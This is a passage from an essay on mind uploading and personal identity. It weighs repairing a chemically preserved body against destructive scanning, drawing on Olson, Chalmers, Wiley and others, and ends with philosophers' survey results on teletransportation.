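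Wiley and Koene try to close that gap. They imagine billions of artificial neurons that settle beside the natural ones and take over at the flip of a switch. They then imagine that engineers scan the brain and build exactly the same device across the room. Only the distance differs, so they ask why a few microns should preserve a person when a few meters would not. That is a fair question, but the weaker step comes earlier, when Chalmers speeds up the gradual replacement. A new part that replaces one percent of a brain joins the other 99 percent, but replacing everything at once leaves nothing for the new parts to join.

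### Breaking the stream of consciousness

Some people who accept gradual replacement reject the trip to Mars because they think a person is a continuous stream of consciousness, which the scan would break. Wiley (2019) answers in *The Stream of Consciousness and Personal Identity* that sleep and anesthesia interrupt the stream too. Wiley responds to the objection that activity continues deeper in the brain by pointing, as Song does, to chilled patients who recovered.

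Wiley then supposes that the stream breaks for good below 12 °C. Hospital records show that doctors revived Alice from below that temperature and Bob from above it. Everyone, including Alice, believes that the original Alice died and that the woman who woke is a copy. Decades later, someone discovers that both readings were wrong and that Bob, not Alice, had fallen below 12 °C. Nothing in either life had revealed the mistake. Wiley concludes that we should not believe in a break that makes no detectable difference.

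Wiley's argument also works against his own view. If no test could show that Bob was a copy, then none could show that the replica on Mars was Greer. This supports Parfit's view that the question may be empty more than it supports Wiley's claim that the replica and the original share an identity.

The cold patients' case also matches only part of the trip to Mars. Wiley lists four breaks in a scan-and-copy procedure: the brain's activity stops and restarts, time passes in between, the new brain is in a new place, and it is made of new matter. The patients went through the first two. Wiley illustrates the change of place with someone carried to another room while asleep, but that person keeps the same brain.

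Barry Dainton and Tim Bayne have a version of the objection that these patients do not refute. They hold that a person survives as long as their capacity for consciousness does, even while they are unconscious. A chilled brain arguably keeps that capacity, since warming it is enough to restore consciousness. But during the minutes Greer's record takes to travel to Mars, there is no brain to have that capacity. Wiley calls their account of gaps in consciousness reasonable, but he thinks a person survives those gaps through memory. Their disagreement rests on imagined cases in which a machine separates someone's stream of experience from their memories. Dainton and Bayne find it obvious that the person goes with the experience rather than the memories, and Wiley finds the opposite equally obvious.

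### Should the traveler expect to see Mars?

Greer's example of the pricked hand shows only that he and a replica living at the same time would have separate experiences, which Song need not deny. If the machine has destroyed him, nobody is left on Earth to miss the hamburger. Greer also cannot taste today the hamburger he will eat tomorrow. He looks forward to it because he expects to be the person eating it, and whether a replica could be that person is what he and Song disagree about. Wiley similarly objects that people who say "you" will stay behind in your old body have already decided which of the two is you.

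The value Song reportedly places on her memories may explain why she would send them to Mars, but not why she should expect to see Mars herself. A novelist may likewise want her book to outlive her without expecting to experience anything when people read it. The forum post *Your transhuman copy is of questionable value to your meat* imagines someone who stores a scan of their mind before rafting on lava. The author doubts that the scan would change anything the person feels if the raft burns.

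*The personal identity dilemma for transhumanism* turns this gap into a general argument. On the intuitive view, identity is a further fact beyond a person's body and psychology, while on the opposing view it is only a matter of psychological or physical patterns. The paper argues, following Parfit, that your own survival matters only if the intuitive view is right, but that the usual case for uploading works only if the opposing view is right. Song could escape the dilemma by wanting only her memories and algorithm to continue, though many of her clients probably want more than that.

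She also has a good reply to Greer. If only memory and character justify looking forward to tomorrow, they justify looking forward to Mars just as well. Greer would have to name something else that connects him to the person who wakes up in his bed, and the obvious candidate is his brain.

But her reply is harder to apply when there are two replicas. Greer knows before he steps into the machine that one replica will get a hamburger and the other will have its hand pricked. He cannot expect to feel both together, because nobody will, and he has no reason to expect one rather than the other. If he should expect neither, then making a second replica has taken away an experience he could have expected had there been only one.

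Wiley says that asking who you will become is "essentially a nonsense question" and that you should instead ask how future people will feel about you. Yet he advises people to insist on destroying the original, "confident of their survival", if they would hate for anyone to wake up feeling that the upload had failed. They could have that confidence about the future only if it made sense to ask who they will become.

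## Repairing the preserved body or scanning it: psychological and biological accounts

Imagine that Nectome has preserved a client perfectly. In one future, machines repair her fixed body molecule by molecule until she wakes up. In another, technicians slice up her brain, scan the slices and run an emulation of her. The repaired woman and the emulation would remember the same childhood. Someone who holds the psychological account may think she survives either way, while a believer in the biological account will think the scan ended her last chance of survival.

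### What Nectome stores and what it asks

Nectome stores the whole body at −32 °C, never a brain alone, so that both repair and scanning remain possible. When a reader of *Less Dead* asked why, Song probably wrote the reply, which mentions "my clients". She thinks future technology could probably rebuild a person from the brain, which contains a model of the body it expects. But she is less than 95 percent confident of this and doesn't want to throw away something that turns out to matter. The spinal cord, for instance, has its own synapses. Someone rebuilt from a brain might also have to help find a body that felt right, which could seem to them like years of physical therapy.

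These reasons concern information and comfort, not identity. The policy matters much more on the biological account, because only the stored body could ever be the client again.

Clients also say how others may revive them. They can rule out destructive uploading, allow it only after 100 years if nothing else is possible, or allow it once 1,000 people have gone first and liked it. Their approval would be weak evidence that the people who chose the scan had survived, because all 1,000 emulations would remember choosing it and might well be pleased with the result either way. The company takes no side, although Song helped found Eon Systems, which works on brain emulation, and was still advising it in 2026.

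A client who permits destructive scanning gives up the chance of having the brain repaired later. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, imagines a series of uploads from one preserved brain, followed by the revival of the brain itself. Destructive scanning would rule out that sequence.

But repair would be very difficult. Another reader asked whether anyone had ever reversed fixation, even in a single cell. Borys Wróbel, Nectome's chief scientist, gave no example. He said the chemical reactions are all reversible in principle, but that bringing a fixed organ or animal back to life would probably take technology about as advanced as undoing the damage from current cryonics. If he is right, Nectome's advantage over cryonics is how much information it preserves, and its clients' bodies would be no easier to revive.

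### Sending an organism as information

In *The Central Dogma of Transhumanism*, Eric Olson makes the biological case against scanning. When you look in a mirror you see an animal exactly your size, and Olson thinks you are that animal. An animal is a material thing that can replace all its matter over time, as people do by eating and breathing. But he argues that it cannot survive replacing all of it at once, which is why nobody can send a dog by telegraph. Whether a scanner leaves the client's body unharmed or scatters its atoms, the body does not travel to the computer.

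Olson adds that the same problem arises if people are brains, because uploading would not move the brain either, just as Goldwater's fax machine does not send the paper. If uploading could move people into computers, people could not be organisms or brains even now.

Some supporters of uploading accept this and say that a person is a pattern of information. Olson replies that patterns never change. If you rearrange a square of chairs into a circle, the chairs have a different pattern, but the square pattern has not become round. People do change, such as when they fall asleep, so they can only be things that have patterns. This is also a problem for anyone who wants to defend uploading with Goldwater's comparison between people and novels.

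Olson thinks the best defense of uploading is the theory that objects consist of stages in time and that any collection of stages makes up an object. Some object would then begin as the client and continue as the emulation. But the theory also implies that there is an object consisting of you until midnight and a stranger afterward, and its survival would not comfort you if you were going to be shot at dawn. The emulation's future would count as the client's survival only if she had selfish reasons to care about it.

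Olson doubts that she would have such reasons. If kidnappers scanned him and made him choose whether they tortured him or the emulation, he would selfishly choose to have the emulation tortured. He admits that he is not very confident about what this proves. Like Greer's pricked hand, the example depends on both the original and the emulation being alive. But Olson says he knows of no philosopher who thinks that destroying the original would give the client a reason to care about the emulation.

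### Does the animal survive fixation?

Olson's argument against scanning does not rule out repair, because repairing a body does not involve sending it anywhere. *Life After Death and the Devastation of the Grave* (Olson 2015) argues that nothing can return after total destruction, meaning decay so complete that nobody could tell what the remains had been. If large pieces of a body were still intact, Olson thinks there would be "room for debate" about whether mending them would bring back the same person. *Radical resurrection and divine commands* (Olson 2018) compares this with a watch in pieces on a jeweler's bench. The jeweler can put the same watch back together because most of its structure remains. A chemically fixed body keeps far more of its structure than that watch does.

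Anna Smajdor goes further in a reply to Olson, arguing that a person is a certain configuration of particles and would necessarily return if the particles came together that way again. On her view, even cremation need not be final. Olson objects that someone could then reassemble both the atoms you had at five and the atoms you have now, and the child and the adult would both be you.

Most philosophers who hold the biological account think an animal stops existing when it dies, and a Nectome client is legally dead before the fixative goes in. She could still survive through repair if death is, as Olson defines it, a stop that no possible medical intervention could reverse. Eberl (2008) explains in *Potentiality, Possibility, and the Irreversibility of Death* that on such a definition, a temporary halt in someone's life functions is not death. The chilled surgical patient therefore stays alive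 throughout. A client whom future doctors could repair would not have died either, even though she was legally dead, but nobody today can know which clients those are.

Even if she has not died, the stored particles may not make up an animal. Peter van Inwagen holds that particles make up an organism only if their activity amounts to a life. Skowronski's *Cryptobiosis and Composition* discusses van Inwagen's example of a cat that freezes solid and later revives. To avoid saying that the cat stops existing and then exists again, van Inwagen suggests that unchanging particles still make up a cat if their activity was a life when they last changed. Skowronski objects that a perfect printed copy of the frozen cat would then not count as an organism, because it had never lived. He proposes instead that particles make up an organism if their arrangement disposes them to live in the right conditions.

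The chilled patient easily passes Skowronski's test because warm blood is enough to revive her. The fixed client seems to fail both tests. The last big change to her particles was a reaction with glutaraldehyde, which is not a life. Reviving her would require undoing that reaction, which would rearrange her particles. On either proposal, her organism stops existing during storage, and the repair would have to bring it back.

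According to Olson, Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider argue that uploading is impossible because material things cannot have gaps in their existence. If they are right, and fixation ends the organism's existence, repair is impossible too. Olson cannot follow their argument against gaps. He suspects that the real obstacle is instead the principle that a thing must cause itself to continue existing. Food and medicine can help an animal stay alive, but they cannot be the only cause of its survival.

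Olson's principle suggests that some repairs would preserve the client better than others. If machines removed the glutaraldehyde and left her proteins where they were, the repaired body would get most of its features from the old one. If they had to strip every cell and rebuild it from a record, the result would be closer to a replica made of old parts. Nobody yet knows which kind of repair a chemically fixed body would need.

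### Memories, brains and souls

On the psychological account, the repaired woman and the emulation both have a good claim to be the client. Their memories must come from the client's, not just match them, since a stranger could in principle hallucinate her childhood by chance. Some supporters of the account require the normal cause, the continued existence of the brain that formed the memories, while Parfit accepts any cause.

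Sydney Shoemaker imagines a machine that reads the states of one brain, erases them and writes them into a blank brain in another body. He thinks the person moves to the new body, as long as the machine makes only one copy. Olson does not know whether any other philosopher has agreed with Shoemaker.

Requiring the normal cause would rule out the emulation but probably allow the repaired body, whose memories would still be in the synapses that learning had changed. The requirement is hard to defend for anyone who cares only about memory and character. A person with a cochlear implant still hears, though by an abnormal route. Someone who insists on the normal cause seems to care about the brain itself, and may do better to defend that view directly.

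Jeff McMahan (1995), in *The Metaphysics of Brain Death*, argues that a person and a human organism are different things, and that each needs its own account of death. This allows a middle position, on which a person survives if the same brain continues to support the same mind. On this view, the client could survive losing the rest of her body, but a scan that destroyed her brain would kill her.

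This position's implications for repair are less clear, because a fixed brain supports no mind. If the brain must keep its capacity for consciousness throughout, the chilled patient meets this requirement but the fixed client probably does not. If the brain only has to support the same mind again later, repair could save the client. The second version seems more reasonable, because a pause does not seem to matter if the same brain produces the same mind afterward.

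On the further-fact view, identity is something beyond body and psychology, such as the presence of the same soul. The repaired woman could then match the client in every molecule and memory and still be someone else. Brown (2024), in *Is Mind-Uploading Possible?*, argues that anyone who believes in both souls and uploading must make implausible assumptions about how a soul gets into a computer. Repair doesn't require a soul to enter a computer, but a believer would still have to say where the soul was during storage.

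The table assumes that each procedure works perfectly and that the emulation is conscious.

| Account | Chilled patient | Repaired body | Single emulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | Survives | Disputed; depends on whether it is the same organism | Does not survive |
| Brain-based | Survives | Survives, unless the capacity for consciousness must never lapse | Does not survive |
| Psychological, normal cause required | Survives | Probably survives | Does not survive |
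| Psychological, any cause accepted | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Further fact | Presumably survives | No way to tell | No way to tell |

Only one of the five accounts clearly supports allowing a scan, and it supports repair equally. A client who is unsure which account is right therefore has a good reason to ask for repair first. That reason is weaker if repair is much less likely to work than scanning, because a client who refuses scanning may then never wake.

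### Changing the speed and the material

A scan replaces living tissue with a computer all at once. Chalmers's example of gradual replacement, in which silicon replaces Dave's brain one percent at a time, helps to separate the change in material from its suddenness.

Suppose machines replaced a healthy woman's neurons with new living neurons over several years. This would resemble the ordinary turnover of matter in her body, and few people would think it had killed her. If the machines instead destroyed her whole body and built a living duplicate from new matter of the same kind, Olson would say that she had died, so the speed of replacement matters on the biological account.

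An animal can survive with an artificial heart, so perhaps it could survive with silicon neurons too, as long as they became working parts of a living body. But Chalmers also allows the replacements to run on a distant computer connected by radio. Once the whole mind ran there, the animal would be left behind, however slowly the change had happened. On the psychological account that accepts any cause of psychological continuity, neither the speed of the change nor the material affects survival.

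Chalmers makes his case as strong as possible by supposing that Dave stays awake. Replacing one neuron would not interrupt Dave's consciousness, so a single stream should continue through the whole process, and Chalmers thinks the person continues with it. Someone who disagrees could say that one particular neuron makes the difference between life and death, which is hard to believe, or that Dave survives less and less as the work goes on. Chalmers replies to the second objection that ordinary turnover might then be slowly killing everyone.

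The step from gradual replacement to an instant scan is still the weak one. Chalmers says a skeptic's best reply is that the intermediate stages carry identity from the old brain to the new one. Olson doubts that anyone accepts gradual uploading while rejecting the instant kind, and asks what could explain the difference. His own principle could explain it, because during gradual replacement the working brain helps to keep itself going at every stage. Corabi and Schneider's objection also distinguishes the cases, since Dave's brain never stops, while the client's would be sliced before her emulation began. Chalmers is reasonably confident that people could survive gradual uploading, but he would hesitate before the destructive kind.

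The client cannot go straight to gradual replacement, because her fixed brain has no activity for new parts to join. Chalmers suggests reviving a preserved brain first and then uploading it gradually. He compares the revival to waking someone from a long coma, but it would still require the repair that scanning was supposed to avoid.

Continuous consciousness does not guarantee a single survivor either. The Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Would You Survive Brain Twinning?* describes a proposal by the neuroscientist Masataka Watanabe. Surgeons would separate the two halves of a patient's brain and connect each to an artificial half, hoping that consciousness would spread into it. They would then join the artificial halves to each other. The patient's consciousness might never break, but it would end up in more than one mind. The post's answer to whether the patient survives is "Maybe. Yes, and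 also no."

### An emulation that feels nothing

An emulation might talk exactly like the client but feel nothing. Brown considers the reply that people survive dreamless sleep, so survival cannot require consciousness. He doubts that an upload with no experience would count as survival, and says that even if it did, it would lack what makes survival worthwhile. A sleeper can also wake up and feel things again, which this emulation could never do.

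Chalmers argues that an emulation would be conscious. Suppose Dave's neurons are gradually replaced with silicon parts that do exactly what the neurons did, so that he behaves normally and keeps saying that he can see red. If his consciousness disappeared along the way, it would have to vanish suddenly, perhaps when a single neuron was replaced, or fade while he sincerely insisted that nothing had changed. Chalmers finds both much less plausible than Dave remaining conscious throughout. If he is right, consciousness depends on how a system's parts work together rather than on what they are made of.

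In *Mind Uploading from the Perspective of Mortal Computation*, Wang (2026) disputes the assumption that silicon could do exactly what neurons do. A neuron's behavior depends on its metabolism, its blood supply and the cells around it. Wang thinks a chip might match the neuron's signals for a while but not its long-term regulation. He argues that consciousness depends on processes that constantly use energy to maintain a particular physical system, and that it ends when the system does. An upload would therefore either feel nothing or have a consciousness other than the client's.

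Wang's first point fairly challenges Chalmers's assumption that perfect replacements are possible, but it does not show that a chip with slightly different behavior would feel nothing. His second point may apply too broadly. He says ordinary turnover is harmless because the brain maintains itself, while uploading replaces that process with outside engineering. Molecular repair would also involve a great deal of outside engineering, so by the same reasoning the woman in the hospital bed might have a new consciousness, even though she has a living human brain.

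Wang reports that Schneider, in her 2019 book *Artificial You*, thinks that emulating a brain's functions does not guarantee consciousness or identity. A client could not find out whether emulations are conscious by waiting for good ones, because an emulation that felt nothing would still convincingly claim to have feelings. The client could avoid this uncertainty by choosing repair, since nobody doubts that a living human brain can be conscious.

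### What philosophers think

Chalmers reports that in the 2009 PhilPapers survey of 931 professional philosophers, 34 percent accepted or leaned toward a psychological view of personal identity, 17 percent a biological view and 12 percent a further-fact view. The rest gave other answers, such as being unsure or thinking there was no fact of the matter. The survey had no question about uploading, but it included one about teletransportation, as in the trip to Mars, which 38 percent considered survival and 31 percent death.

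| View of personal identity | Teletransportation is survival | Teletransportation is death |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological | 67% | 22% |
| Biological | 12% | 70% |
| Further fact | 33% | 47% |

These figures are an imperfect guide to opinion about emulation. The teletransporter produces a living human body, so a philosopher could expect to survive it and still doubt that a computer would be conscious. The teletransporter case is also of little use for judging opinion about repair, because repair would keep much of the client's original matter.

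A survey can show how opinion divides and which beliefs tend to go together, but not who is right. Of the philosophers who favored a psychological view, 22 percent thought the teletransporter would kill the traveler, so a client who believes that memory and character make her who she is still has to decide whether to allow a scan.
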